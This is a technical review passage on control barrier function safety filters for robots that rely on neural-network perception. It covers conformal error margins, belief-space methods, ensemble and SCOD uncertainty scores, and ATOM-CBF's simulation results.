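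The proof also has a small gap. It compares the measurement at a state with the measurement at the nearest grid point using the same noise value for both, although the model allows the noise distribution to differ between the two points. The argument is sound if the distributions are the same.

### One measurement, one held input

When a filter works in continuous time, random noise also makes the estimate, and therefore the input, jump from moment to moment, so the analysis requires stochastic calculus. Yang and colleagues avoid this with a sampled-data controller, which takes a measurement at time t_i, computes one input and holds it until t_{i+1}.

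While the controller holds the input, the true state drifts away from the estimate. Let F̄ be the fastest rate at which the state can change, and let Δ be a number larger than ε. The controller schedules its next measurement for

t_{i+1} = t_i + (Δ − ε)/F̄.

If the error was at most ε at the moment of measurement, the true state stays within Δ of the estimate for the whole interval. The filter can therefore use the MR-CBF condition from the Segway with Δ in place of ε, and the same proof applies. The theorem states that

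Prob( x(t) ∈ C for all t in [t_i, t_{i+1}) ) ≥ 1 − α.

A larger Δ lets the controller measure less often but makes the filter more cautious. As before, the theorem assumes that some input satisfies the tightened condition.

### The car in the corridor

The test used a simulated F1/10 car, a one-tenth-scale model racing car, which had to drive along a corridor 1.5 m wide and turn a corner. A feedforward network estimated the car's position and heading from 64 lidar rays. Yang and colleagues added exponentially distributed noise to every ray, which always makes the measured distance too long, unlike the symmetric Gaussian noise that many methods assume. They trained the network on 400,000 data points and calibrated it on another 12,500.

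They chose a miss rate of 25%, which is high for a safety method. Calibration gave ε = 0.34, and they set Δ to 0.35. On a straight stretch, the filter keeps the estimated position at least 0.35 m from each wall, which leaves a lane 0.8 m wide. During the runs, 75% of the errors were below 0.32, so the margin covered slightly more than the required 75%. In 100 runs of 30 seconds, the car stayed safe in 93% with this filter and in 16% with a standard CBF filter that treated the estimate as exact.

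The comparison shows that a margin helps a great deal when the noise is this strong, but not that conformal calibration is a better way to choose the margin, because no other filter in the test had one. The corridor and the noise were the same in calibration and the test runs, so the experiment didn't test the filter on unfamiliar inputs.

### From one step to a whole run

The theorem's 75% guarantee applies to a single interval between measurements, so the 93% does not confirm it. For m intervals, Yang and colleagues prove a probability of at least (1 − α)^m, assuming the noise is independent across measurements. Even with α = 5%, this bound is only 0.6% after 100 intervals.

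The race car takes many more steps than that. Its input limits allow a top speed of about 1.4 m/s, so with Δ − ε = 0.01 m it must measure every 7 milliseconds, or about 4,200 times in 30 seconds. The theorem therefore guarantees a safe run with probability at least 0.75^4,200, which is less than 10⁻⁵⁰⁰. In practice the car did far better, because an error slightly above the margin in one step rarely causes a collision and the next measurement usually corrects it. The 93% is an experimental result that the theorem does not guarantee.

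A useful guarantee for a run needs a much smaller miss rate per step. The simplest way to calculate it is the union bound: the probability that at least one of m steps fails is at most the sum of their individual probabilities, mα, however the failures depend on one another. To be safe with 95% probability over 100 steps, the miss rate per step must be

α = 0.05/100 = 0.0005,

and the conformal rule then needs at least 1/0.0005 − 1 = 1,999 calibration errors. With exactly 1,999, the margin is the largest of them. The product formula, which assumes independent noise, lowers the requirement only to 1,950. In the grid method these are measurements per grid point, so a grid of 1,000 points needs about two million. For the 4,200 steps of the race car the requirement is about 84,000 per grid point, when the entire calibration set had 12,500. Yang and colleagues name a more sample-efficient calibration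 scheme as future work.

Engineers can also calibrate on whole runs by applying the conformal rule to the largest error from each run. With 99 recorded runs, the 95th smallest of these maxima bounds the error at every step of a new run with 95% probability, without a union bound. But entire runs must now be exchangeable, so the recorded runs and the new run must have the same environment and controller.

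### A wall missing from the calibration data

Suppose the car from the earlier sections has a margin of 0.3 m with 95% coverage, calibrated on images of ordinary walls. It approaches an unfamiliar obstacle whose distance the network overestimates by a constant 2 m. The margin reduces the impact speed from 1 m/s to 0.7 m/s but doesn't prevent the collision.

The counting argument fails because its first step assumes that the new error is equally likely to take any rank, but an error of 2 m is certain to rank above calibration errors of a few centimetres. More images of ordinary walls would not help, because they would only give a more precise estimate of the 95th percentile of a distribution that the new error does not come from. If a tenth of the obstacles in operation are unfamiliar and the margin fails at all of them, coverage drops from 95% to 85.5% overall and is zero for the unfamiliar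 obstacles.

The 0.3 m margin is computed before the drive and does not change with the camera's input. Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the miss rate in response to errors, but this requires measuring them during operation.

### A controller that changes its own errors

The environment changed in that example, but a controller can also cause a shift itself by driving into states that the calibration runs did not cover. Changing the margin changes how the car drives, which in turn changes the errors that engineers use to compute the margin.

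*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) addresses this circularity for errors in the dynamics model. The controller has the exact state, but its model of how the state changes is wrong by an unknown amount. The filter adds a margin r for this error, and the method calibrates r on the largest error in each run.

They give an example in which calibration makes a safe system unsafe. The model predicts ẋ = u, while the true system follows ẋ = −(1 + x)u, so the input acts in the opposite direction. The system must keep x ≥ 0 and starts somewhere between 0 and 1. The calibration controller always applies u = −0.3, which makes x rise, so every calibration run is safe. With 90% coverage and runs of 2 seconds, the margin is about 1.34. The filter is based on the model, so it requires an input of at least 1.34 − 0.5x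 to push x upwards. This input actually pushes x down, and every run leaves the safe set. The model error also exceeds the supposed 90% bound in every run, because it grows with the size of the input.

To prevent this, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues change the margin in episodes and limit how much each change can increase the error. In episode j they run the current controller, which uses margin r_j, from a number of random starting states. From the largest model error of each run they compute a conformal bound q_j. This bound is valid for the current controller but not for the next one. They therefore calculate a sensitivity η such that changing the margin by some amount changes the largest error of a run by at most η times that amount. The next margin is the smallest one that satisfies

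r_{j+1} ≥ q_j + η|r_{j+1} − r_j|.

The last term is the shift budget, an allowance for errors that the new controller may add. For example, if the current margin is 1, the conformal bound is 1.3 and η is 0.3, the next margin is about 1.43. A margin of 1.3 would not allow for these added errors.

The resulting guarantee covers a complete run. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, the next controller keeps a new run safe with probability at least 1 − α. The ordinary conformal guarantee averages over calibration sets as well as new runs, whereas this one limits the probability of drawing an unlucky calibration set to δ. This requires a larger quantile of the errors. With 200 runs, α = 10% and δ = 5%, the bound is the 198th smallest error, compared with the 181st under the ordinary rule.

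They tested the method on a simulated robot that had to cross a maze of 17 round obstacles. Each of the 20 episodes used 200 runs for calibration and 500 for evaluation, with a target coverage of 90%. A margin calibrated only once covered the error in 66.8% of runs. Recalibrating in every episode without a shift budget gave 87.2%, and the full method gave 99.8%. All three kept the robot safe in every run, so the full method's corrected error bound prevented no additional collisions in this maze. On an inverted pendulum, calibrating once also worked well.

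The sensitivity η is the weak point. The value given by its formula grows exponentially with the length of the run, so it can be very conservative for long runs. Engineers can instead estimate η from data, with some loss of confidence. The closed-form update requires η below 1, and the convergence proof requires η below 1/3.

None of this bounds perception error. One could try the same scheme with each run's largest perception error as the score, but the proof assumes that errors change gradually as the controller changes, and a network's error can jump when an obstacle comes into view. The shift budget also does not cover fog or a new obstacle, because it accounts only for changes that the margin causes.

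Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues list the race-car method among those that require exchangeable data and do not apply under distribution shift. This is right for shift in the environment but seems too harsh for shift that the controller causes, because the grid method bounds the error separately at each state. In principle, its margin holds wherever the controller takes the car within the grid, and this guarantee is why the method needs so many calibration measurements.

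### Assuming a noise model instead

Belief-space barrier functions also give probabilistic guarantees, but they derive them from an assumed model of the noise. The robot maintains a belief, a probability distribution over its possible states, which a Kalman filter updates with each measurement. The barrier is then a function of the belief. For the car and the wall, with a Gaussian belief of mean d̂ and standard deviation σ, it has the form

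h_b = d̂ − 1 − cσ,

where c depends on the accepted risk. At the risk level of 0.1% that Walia, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Space Control of Safety-Critical Systems Under State-Dependent Measurement Noise*, use in their simulations, c is about 3.4. The margin shrinks when measurements make the belief more precise, which a fixed conformal margin cannot do.

The guarantee then depends on σ, which comes from the noise model. Walia and colleagues compared a filter that assumes constant noise with one that assumes noise proportional to the measured quantity, as it was in the simulated sensor. In 100 runs with a simulated vehicle on a winding path, the proportional-noise filter never failed, while the constant-noise filter failed in about 14% of runs. The constant-noise filter nevertheless reported less uncertainty, with an average variance of 0.128 against 0.301. In fog, a belief-space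 filter may likewise report a narrow belief around a wrong state. Walia and colleagues exclude lighting and occlusion from the errors that their noise model represents.

In *Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to an unknown number of moving objects. They represent the belief as a set of weighted particles, where the total weight in any region is the expected number of objects there. For a 5% risk, the filter keeps this number below about 0.05 in the region where an object would make the robot unsafe. They tested it on an underwater vehicle with a sonar. The guarantee again assumes a known measurement model, and it also assumes that the objects' motion is known.

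### Checking coverage after a change of environment

Leeman, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *VISION-SLS*, plan a trajectory together with a feedback controller and tighten the safety constraints to allow for perception error. Instead of using the noise model or the conformal rule, they bound the error with a polynomial in the state, fitted above the errors in a calibration set. The fit tolerates some outliers at a penalty, so even calibration errors may exceed the bound. They evaluate the bound by its empirical coverage, the share of cases in which the error stays within it. This measurement comes with no probabilistic guarantee, though they mention conformal prediction as a way to obtain one.

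On the F1/10 task, with data generated by the code of Yang and colleagues, the method of Leeman and colleagues was safe in 100% of runs, compared with the 93% reported earlier. Leeman and colleagues attribute the difference to planning the trajectory and the controller together, so the result is weak evidence about which error bound is better. On another simulated car, which steered by overhead camera images, their method violated constraints in 1.6% of 750 runs. The guarantee rules out violations if all its assumptions hold, so in those runs either an assumed bound was too small or the numerical solution was inaccurate.

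They state that the bound is most reliable near the calibration data. For a new environment, they propose keeping the perception map and refitting only the bound, and they report that a small number of samples gives high coverage. Refitting takes much less work than retraining, but it still requires images with known states from the new environment. Someone also has to notice that the environment is new before the robot drives through it with the old bound.

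## How a network's output is scored for unfamiliar inputs

To detect a new environment while driving, a robot needs an uncertainty score Unc(y) as well as the estimated distance. The score should be low for familiar measurements and high for unfamiliar ones, and the robot has to compute it from the measurement y alone. Deep ensembles do this by comparing the outputs of several networks, and a method called SCOD does it by examining how one network's output depends on its weights. Both often separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones very well, but neither provides the error bound that the measurement-robust filter requires.

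### Five networks and their disagreement

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed training several networks, five by default, with the same architecture on the same data. The networks differ only in their random starting weights and the order in which they process the examples. Training pushes all of them towards the recorded distances, so they agree on images like those in the training set. Training has not forced them to agree on other images, so they may extrapolate differently.

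The score is the variance of their outputs. For a state with several components, Yun and Azizan use

Unc(y) = (1/M) Σ ‖x̂_m‖² − ‖x̄‖²,

where M is the number of networks, x̂_m is the estimate from network m and x̄ is the average estimate. This is the sum of the variances of the components. If the state consists of a distance and an angle, the formula adds square metres to square radians, so the size of the score depends on the units.

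Suppose five networks estimate the distance to a wall that is really 3 m away, in three different images:

| Outputs (m) | Average (m) | Variance (m²) | Error of the average (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0, 3.1, 2.9, 3.0, 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.004 | 0 |
| 2.0, 4.5, 3.0, 5.0, 3.5 | 3.6 | 1.14 | 0.6 |
| 5.0, 5.1, 4.9, 5.0, 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.004 | 2.0 |

The second image has a score 285 times that of the first, which is how the method should work. The third has the same score as the first but an error of 2 m. The low wall from the car example could produce this result, because all five networks learned from the same images that a wall of this apparent height is 5 m away.

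A short identity shows what the score leaves out:

(1/M) Σ ‖x̂_m − x‖² = Unc(y) + ‖x̄ − x‖².

The left side is the average squared error of the five networks. For the third image it is 4.004, and the score accounts for only 0.004 of that. The other 4 is the squared error of the networks' average output, which nobody can compute without the true state x.

In the original method, each network also estimates the noise in its output, and the total variance is the average of these noise estimates plus the disagreement. On a toy problem with 20 training points, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this total described the uncertainty better than the disagreement of ordinary networks. Yun and Azizan use only the disagreement because they want to measure epistemic uncertainty. In both versions, engineers must train five networks, and the robot must run all five on every image.

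### Errors that all the networks share

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that this blind spot is not specific to ensembles. Statisticians divide a model's expected error into noise, variance and bias. Variance is the part that changes from one training run or dataset to another, and it is the only part that disagreement can reveal. Bias is the error that remains when predictions are averaged over all those runs and datasets. Even a large network can be biased, because training on limited data requires regularisation, which favours smooth functions over the true one.

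In one demonstration, an ensemble of ten networks learned a one-dimensional function that is hard to learn on its left side. The networks all missed the true function there in the same way, so their disagreement stayed low. Their noise estimates were high, although the data in that region contained almost no noise. An engineer reading these outputs would have attributed the model's error to sensor noise.

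The ensemble also missed part of the variance because its members were all trained on the same dataset. When Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 datasets and trained ten networks on each, the outputs varied more than the ensemble indicated. The other methods they tested also underestimated the variance. They advise users in safety-critical applications to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds, but a safety filter needs an upper bound.

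Adding networks to an ensemble does not correct bias. In a physics regression problem, *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) found a bias that arose because the networks were too limited to represent the function. Ensembling did not remove it, and only using more expressive networks reduced it significantly.

Letting the networks share most of their weights saves computation but can make the problem worse. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, examined a published ensemble of five networks that predicts the motion of a four-legged robot. The networks shared 89% of their parameters, so they could disagree only about information that the shared part passed on. In Singh's rebuilt version, five separately trained models brought the disagreement about twice as close to the real error at 100 prediction steps. They also had 3.5 times as many parameters, so separation may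 not explain the whole gain.

Disagreement between networks can still be a useful warning under real shifts. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) used deep ensembles to predict El Niño in a simulated climate. As warming moved sea temperatures and winds away from their earlier distribution, disagreement reliably signalled the growth in prediction error, while the estimated noise became less reliable. The method works when the networks extrapolate differently but fails when they have all learned the same wrong rule, and the score alone is not enough to tell which is the case.

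### SCOD: which weights the training data determined

*Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Sharma, Azizan and Pavone, 2021) introduces SCOD, a method for scoring the outputs of a single existing network without retraining it. Many settings of a network's weights fit its training data about equally well. SCOD measures how much the output for a new image changes between these settings. If the output changes, the training data did not determine it.

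A network with two weights is enough to see how. Let the estimated distance be

d̂ = w₁a + w₂b,

where a describes the apparent size of the wall and b the amount of haze. Suppose that all 1,000 training images are clear and, for simplicity, have a = 1 and b = 0. Training determines w₁, but w₂ could have any value. A new clear image gives an output that does not depend on w₂. For a foggy image with b = 2, every unit of change in w₂ moves the output by 2 m.

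For a real network, let J(y) be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to all the weights. For regression with squared error, the Fisher information matrix of one input is

F(y) = J(y)ᵀJ(y).

If the weights change by a small vector δ, the squared change in the output is approximately δᵀF(y)δ. This is the local curvature to which the method's name refers. Averaging F over the n training inputs gives a matrix F_D, which describes the weight changes that affect predictions on the training data. SCOD then treats the weights as uncertain, with a Gaussian distribution around their trained values and covariance

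Σ = ½(nF_D + I/(2s²))⁻¹.

I is the identity matrix, and s sets how far the weights may vary in directions that the data leave open. The score is the expected squared change in the output:

Unc(y) = trace(F(y)Σ).

With s = 1, the clear image in the example scores 0.0005 and the foggy one about 4. A low wall in clear weather, seen from a distance where a = 1, also scores 0.0005, no matter how wrong the estimated distance is. SCOD misses this error for the same reason the ensemble does.

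These matrices are far too large to use directly. One of the networks in the SCOD experiments, TaxiNet, estimates a taxiing aircraft's heading and its distance from the runway centreline from the images of a wing-mounted camera. It has 11 million weights, so F_D would have more than 10¹⁴ entries. Fortunately, only a few directions in the space of weights matter much for the training data. Let λ_i be the k largest eigenvalues of F_D and u_i the corresponding directions. The score is then approximately

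s²‖J(y)‖² − s² Σ_i [λ_i/(λ_i + 1/(2ns²))]·‖J(y)u_i‖².

The first term measures how strongly the output depends on the weights overall, and subtracting the sum removes the part of that dependence that the training data constrain. Leaving out the minor directions makes the sum too small, so the approximation overestimates the exact score.

Sharma and colleagues find the main directions without storing F_D. They multiply each input's contribution by small random matrices and add up the results in a single pass over the data, producing a "sketch". The sketch's memory use grows with the number of weights times a sketch size T. They use a T of at least 6k + 4, where k is the number of directions kept. For TaxiNet they kept 7 directions with T = 46, and processing 30,000 images took less than half an hour. During operation, each image requires a forward pass, one backward pass per output and a multiplication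 by the k stored directions.

### AUROC and the early results

Researchers usually evaluate such scores by the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of unfamiliar inputs that raise an alarm against the share of familiar inputs that raise a false alarm, as the alarm threshold varies. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input has a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting half. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a score that does no better than chance.

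For example, if three familiar images score 0.004, 0.006 and 0.010, and three unfamiliar ones score 0.008, 0.5 and 1.14, the unfamiliar image has the higher score in eight of the nine familiar-unfamiliar pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89.

Sharma and colleagues compared SCOD with deep ensembles and with two earlier methods based on curvature, Local Ensembles and KFAC Laplace. In their regression tests, a network trained on red wines had to rate white ones, a network that estimates the rotation of a handwritten digit 2 received other digits and unfamiliar angles, and TaxiNet, trained on clear mornings, received images from cloudy weather and later times of day. The AUROC values, with TaxiNet's computing time per image in the last column, were:

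| Method | Wine | Rotated digits | TaxiNet | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOD | 0.966 | 0.909 | 0.995 | 18.1 ms |
| SCOD, last layers only | 0.963 | 0.952 | 1.000 | 7.3 ms |
| Deep ensemble | 0.870 | 0.788 | 1.000 | 30.8 ms |
| Local Ensembles | 0.933 | 0.677 | 0.842 | 13.9 ms |
| KFAC Laplace | 0.945 | 0.779 | 0.994 | 106.8 ms |

In 2021 this was a strong result for a method that needs no retraining. The results for classification were less clear. On the CIFAR-10 dataset of small photographs, SCOD on the full network scored 0.908, while the spread of the classifier's output probabilities scored 0.922 with a fraction of the computation. Restricting SCOD to the last layers raised its score to 0.932.

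In another test, Sharma and colleagues took TaxiNet images from a whole clear day and labelled an image as out of distribution if the network's error on it exceeded a threshold. This tested whether a score could detect large errors, which is closer to what a controller needs than detecting new conditions. SCOD and the ensemble both detected these errors almost perfectly, but the test covered only a mild shift and a single error threshold.

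### From a ranking to an error bound

*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) points out that AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. In the example with six images, changing the highest score from 1.14 to 0.51, or to 1,000, leaves the AUROC at 0.89. A safety filter that derived its margin from the score would behave very differently at 0.51 than at 1,000.

The usual test also never compares unfamiliar images with one another. Suppose every familiar image scores below 0.1, an unfamiliar image with an error of 2 m scores 0.2, and another with an error of 10 cm scores 1. The AUROC is a perfect 1, even though the more dangerous unfamiliar image has the lower score. An unfamiliar image also does not necessarily cause a large error, since a network may estimate distance correctly in front of a wall of an unfamiliar colour.

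Detecting that an input is new and bounding the error it causes are therefore separate tasks. Detection is enough for a robot that can simply stop. Engineers can set the alarm threshold by applying the conformal rule from the race-car section to the scores of 99 familiar images. A new familiar image then has at most a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. At 15 images per second, that could still mean 45 false alarms a minute, and the rule doesn't guarantee how many unfamiliar images the detector will catch. Even a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 can score 1% of unfamiliar images below every familiar one, and a threshold low enough to catch those would also flag every familiar image.

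The filter from the Segway experiments needs an error margin ε, so a warning that an input is unfamiliar is not enough. To convert a score into ε, engineers have to measure how errors grow with the score on images whose true states they know. Those images are usually familiar, so the relation may not hold for unfamiliar ones. The scale of the score also depends on the method. On one tabular dataset, *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) found that Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network repeatedly with random parts switched off, gave much higher epistemic uncertainty on familiar data than a deep ensemble did.

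A score can rank inputs well but still give a poor estimate of the size of the error. In a recent lidar experiment by Yun and Azizan, SCOD had an AUROC of 0.956, but error intervals scaled by its score contained the true distance only 20.6% of the time.

Singh found the same pattern in the ensemble for the four-legged robot. Over predictions of up to 100 steps, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90, where 1 means identical order. If the disagreement had been a correct standard deviation, 68% of errors would have been smaller than it, but only 4.6% were. Part of this gap arose because the software fed the average prediction back to all the members at each step, which stopped their disagreement from accumulating. But the disagreement was already too small by a factor of 6.6 after one step, and this factor rose to 31 at 100 steps, so no constant correction would have worked.

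Singh's evidence comes from one robot and one small dataset, and the model predicted motion from joint measurements instead of images. The published model may also have trained on the data he used. If so, the result is more worrying for OOD inputs, because the scale was wrong even in a familiar environment.

### What no score can detect

Some failures occur with any scoring method. For example, if a low wall at 3 m and a high wall at 5 m produce the same image, every score computed from that image is the same for both walls.

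A related limit applies to whole distributions of images. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) restates and extends a 2021 result by Zhang and colleagues about detectors that reduce an input to a single number, as deep ensembles and SCOD both do. Many different images share each score, so one can replace familiar images with others that have the same scores and leave the frequency of every score unchanged. The new images follow a different distribution, but a test based on the score raises an alarm for them exactly as often as for familiar images. The result proves that such distributions exist, but not that a robot is likely to meet one.

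Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, studied when an algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar classes without examples of them. They proved that in several settings no algorithm can guarantee this, and noted that some conditions behind these theorems may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, showed that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker requirement called non-uniform learnability. Roughly, this lets the number of training examples needed depend on the particular problem, instead of requiring one number to suffice for all. Even then, an engineer who does not know the unfamiliar conditions in advance cannot tell whether the training set is large enough.

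A robot could adjust its alarm threshold during operation as the scores of new images drift, for example with the seasons. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves that without labels such a procedure cannot always distinguish harmless drift from unfamiliar inputs. Suppose that 5% of familiar images used to score above the threshold and 14.5% of all images do now. The light may have changed while the images remain harmless, or 10% of the images may now show something new, with scores like those of the most unusual familiar images. The robot would record the same scores in both cases, so any rule that relies only on scores has to treat them alike. A rule that raises the threshold until only 5% of images trigger an alarm is right in the first case but catches only about a third of the new images in the second. To tell the cases apart, the robot would need the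 true state for at least some of the images.

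## Unseen obstacles and fog: a safety margin that grows with uncertainty

ATOM-CBF, which Yun and Azizan presented at a conference on learning and control in June 2026, sets an error margin in proportion to an uncertainty score. An unfamiliar lidar scan or camera image raises the score, and the larger margin makes the measurement-robust filter restrict the robot more. In simulations with unfamiliar obstacles and fog, robots with this filter never collided, while robots with a standard CBF filter collided in 18% of runs in one test and 97% in the other. The method offers no guarantee for unfamiliar inputs, and one of its two versions left the car stuck in two runs out of three.

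### From a score to a margin

Before deployment, engineers collect a calibration set of familiar measurements whose true states they know. They compute the score Unc(y) of each one and discard those whose score differs from the mean by more than a chosen width γ. For the rest, they divide the perception error by the score and keep the largest ratio. Each component j of the state has its own ratio:

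φ_j = max |x̂_j − x_j| / Unc(y).

During operation, the robot computes the score of each new measurement and sets

ε(y) = Unc(y)·‖φ‖.

The filter uses this margin in place of the constant ε in the MR-CBF condition from the Segway experiments and leaves the rest of the program unchanged. During operation, the robot doesn't need true states or information about how the new conditions differ from the old ones.

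In the example of the car and the wall, this margin can be much too large or much too small. Suppose the worst calibration image had an error of 2 cm at a score of 0.004, a ratio of 5. For the foggy image in the previous section, the five networks disagreed, with a score of 1.14 and an average estimate of 3.6 m. The margin is 5.7 m, so the speed limit is 3.6 − 1 − 5.7 = −3.1 m/s and the car has to reverse, although the actual error was only 0.6 m. For the low wall, the networks agreed on 5 m and the score was 0.004. The margin is 2 cm but the error is 2 m, so the filter allows almost 4 m/s where 2 m/s is safe.

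### The largest ratio and the outliers

Dividing errors by an uncertainty score is an established technique in conformal prediction, which would then use a quantile of the ratios, such as the 95th percentile. Yun and Azizan use the maximum instead, because conformal prediction's coverage guarantee does not hold for unfamiliar scans and because they see no evidence that an epistemic score is directly related to the quantiles of the error.

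Taking the maximum ratio is very cautious on familiar data. In the lidar test, 34,076 scans remained after filtering for the SCOD score. By the counting argument from the race-car section, the largest of their ratios has about a 99.997% chance of covering a new familiar scan that would also pass the filter.

But a maximum can depend on a single scan. If the network makes an ordinary error of 15 cm on a scan whose score happens to be ten times lower than usual, the ratio is ten times higher, and so is every margin that the robot later computes. This is why the method discards outliers first. Yun and Azizan set γ to one standard deviation σ of the scores, which removed about 15% of the 40,000 lidar scans. They then varied γ, with 1,000 runs for each setting:

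| Filter width γ | φ for distance | Goal reached | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ | 0.0369 | 96.1% | 3.9% |
| 2σ | 0.0396 | 92.5% | 7.5% |
| 4σ | 0.0396 | 90.3% | 9.7% |
| 5σ | 0.0857 | 28.3% | 71.7% |

No run ended in a collision. At 5σ, φ is the same as without filtering. The ratios at 2σ and 4σ are almost identical, so the difference of 2.2 percentage points between them is probably due to chance.

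The filter also removes scans with unusually high scores, which may be the most informative ones. The scan that more than doubles φ at 5σ must have a score between four and five standard deviations from the mean. Given the published mean and standard deviation, it could have either a score of about 1 and an error of 6 to 12 cm, or a score of about 7.5 and an error of about 65 cm, and the published numbers fit both. With the low score, it would be the harmless kind of outlier that Yun and Azizan describe. With the high score, it would resemble unfamiliar scans more than most of the calibration set does, and its error would be evidence that errors grow faster than the score.

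### Small circles in training, large stars in the test

The first experiment simulated an F1Tenth car, the type of model racing car also used in the conformal prediction test, with a lidar of 1,080 rays. A convolutional network estimated the distance d to a single fixed obstacle and the angle α between the car's heading and the direction to the obstacle. Yun and Azizan trained the network on circular obstacles with radii of 0.1 to 0.5 m and tested it on squares, triangles and stars with sides of 1.5 to 2 m. The nominal controller used the car's true position and drove straight towards a goal behind the obstacle, so the filter had to intervene.

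The barrier was

h = |α| − arcsin(r/d),

where r is the radius of the smallest circle around the obstacle. The second term is half the angle that this circle takes up when seen from the car. So h is the angle by which the car's heading clears the edge of the circle, and it is negative whenever the car points at the circle, even from far away.

| Filter | Obstacles | Goal reached | Deadlock | Collision |
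|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBF | circles | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Standard CBF | unfamiliar | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
| ATOM-CBF with SCOD | unfamiliar | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| ATOM-CBF with ensemble | unfamiliar | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

With SCOD, the filter eliminated the collisions and got the car to its goal far more often than the standard filter did. The result is strong, but the task was easier than it sounds because Yun and Azizan assumed that the obstacle's size, r, was known. Unfamiliar obstacles therefore caused errors in the network's estimates of distance and direction, but not in the size the filter used.

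### Why the better detector stopped the car

The ensemble distinguished unfamiliar scans from familiar ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.997 against 0.956 for SCOD, but it produced far more deadlocks. Yun and Azizan attribute the extra deadlocks to how sharply its scores rose on unfamiliar scans. The ensemble's scores were often at least ten times as high on unfamiliar scans as on familiar ones, while SCOD's mean score was roughly 2.5 times as high.

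The published constants show what these jumps do to the filter. The figures from here to the end of this subsection are arithmetic from those constants, and Yun and Azizan do not report them. Multiplying each mean score by its ‖φ‖ gives a typical margin of about 0.18 with SCOD and 0.20 with the ensemble on familiar scans. On unfamiliar scans, SCOD's margin rises to about 0.44 and the ensemble's to 2 or more. For this car, the filter's condition is

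L_g h(x̂)·u ≥ 4·(ε − h(x̂)) + 0.4·ε·‖u‖.

The filter in effect subtracts the margin ε from h, which is an angle in radians. A margin of 0.44 lowers the car's calculated clearance by 25°, and a margin of 2 lowers it by 115°.

With the obstacle ahead, the car increases h fastest by turning away at its maximum of 1.5 radians per second without driving forwards. This satisfies the condition once the heading clears the circle by about 8° if ε is 0.44, but only once it clears the circle by 110° if ε is 2. A square with 2 m sides, seen from 4 m away, adds 21° to both figures. With ε at 2, the car would have to point mostly backwards before any command was acceptable, and its goal is behind the obstacle.

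When no command satisfies the condition, the slack variable lets the filter return the one that violates it least. At a margin of 0.44, that command is still a useful turn. But the last term of the condition also grows with the margin ε, and once ε exceeds 2.5, turning adds more to the required buffer than to the rate of change of h. The command with the smallest violation is then to stay still. The ensemble's margin reaches 2.5 when the score is about 12 times its mean on familiar inputs. This fits a run that Yun and Azizan plot, in which the ensemble version stopped at the start while the SCOD version drove to the goal.

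Deadlock is a common problem for filters that allow for estimation errors. *Confidence-Adaptive Lipschitz-Managed Control Barrier Functions for Risk-Aware Control* (van Dolderen, 2025) describes robots that get stuck in narrow passages even though a safe path exists, and proposes a modified filter to reduce this.

### A four-legged robot in fog

In the second experiment, a simulated Unitree Go2 robot estimated the distance and direction of an obstacle from a head-mounted colour camera. Yun and Azizan trained the robot's network on high-contrast scenes with a sphere. For the test, they replaced the sphere with a cube and changed the lighting to imitate dense fog, so the obstacle barely stood out from the background. They designed the nominal controller to steer the robot into the obstacle.

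Each filter had 100 trials. The standard filter led to collisions in 2% of trials in the familiar scenes and 97% in the fog. Neither adaptive filter had a collision in the fog, and both scores had an AUROC above 0.99.

This test had no goal, so it cannot show how much mobility the robot lost. A robot that never moved would also have scored 0%, and the constants suggest that this one may have barely moved. Λ_g is 1.66 for this robot instead of 0.4. At a distance of a few metres, once the margin exceeds about 0.6, any movement adds more to the buffer than it can add to the rate of change of h. The typical margin on familiar images was already about 0.27 with SCOD and 0.42 with the ensemble. If SCOD's score rose 2.5-fold here too, its margin reached 0.68. The ensemble's margin would have passed 0.6 with a rise of less than 50%. Yun and Azizan do not report how far the robots walked, so this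 remains an inference.

### A margin that was usually too small

The MR-CBF theorem guarantees safety only if the perception error never exceeds the margin. To see how often the margins were large enough, Yun and Azizan drew an interval of Unc(y)·φ_j on either side of each estimate in the lidar test and counted the time steps in which it contained the true value:

| Score | True distance in interval | True angle in interval |
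|---|---|---|
| SCOD | 20.58% | 54.35% |
| Ensemble | 70.27% | 99.99% |

With SCOD, the true distance was inside its interval in only 20.58% of steps. The filter's margin combines both components and is about 11% wider than the distance interval, so the theorem's premise may have held slightly more often than that. But the premise clearly failed in most steps, so the theorem cannot explain why the car never collided in 1,000 runs.

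Yun and Azizan say that high coverage was not their goal, and they do not investigate why the car stayed safe without it. The setup suggests two possible explanations, both of them inferences. First, errors in distance matter little when the obstacle is far away. At 4 m from a square with 2 m sides, a 1 m error in distance changes h by only about 0.1 radians, well within a margin of 0.44. Second, the network may often have underestimated the distance, which is the safer error, because from 4 m such a square takes up about as much of the lidar's view as the largest training circle does from 1.4 m. Even with no margin, the standard filter got stuck in 18.4% of runs, which also suggests underestimates, but it collided in 18%, so some errors must have been dangerous.

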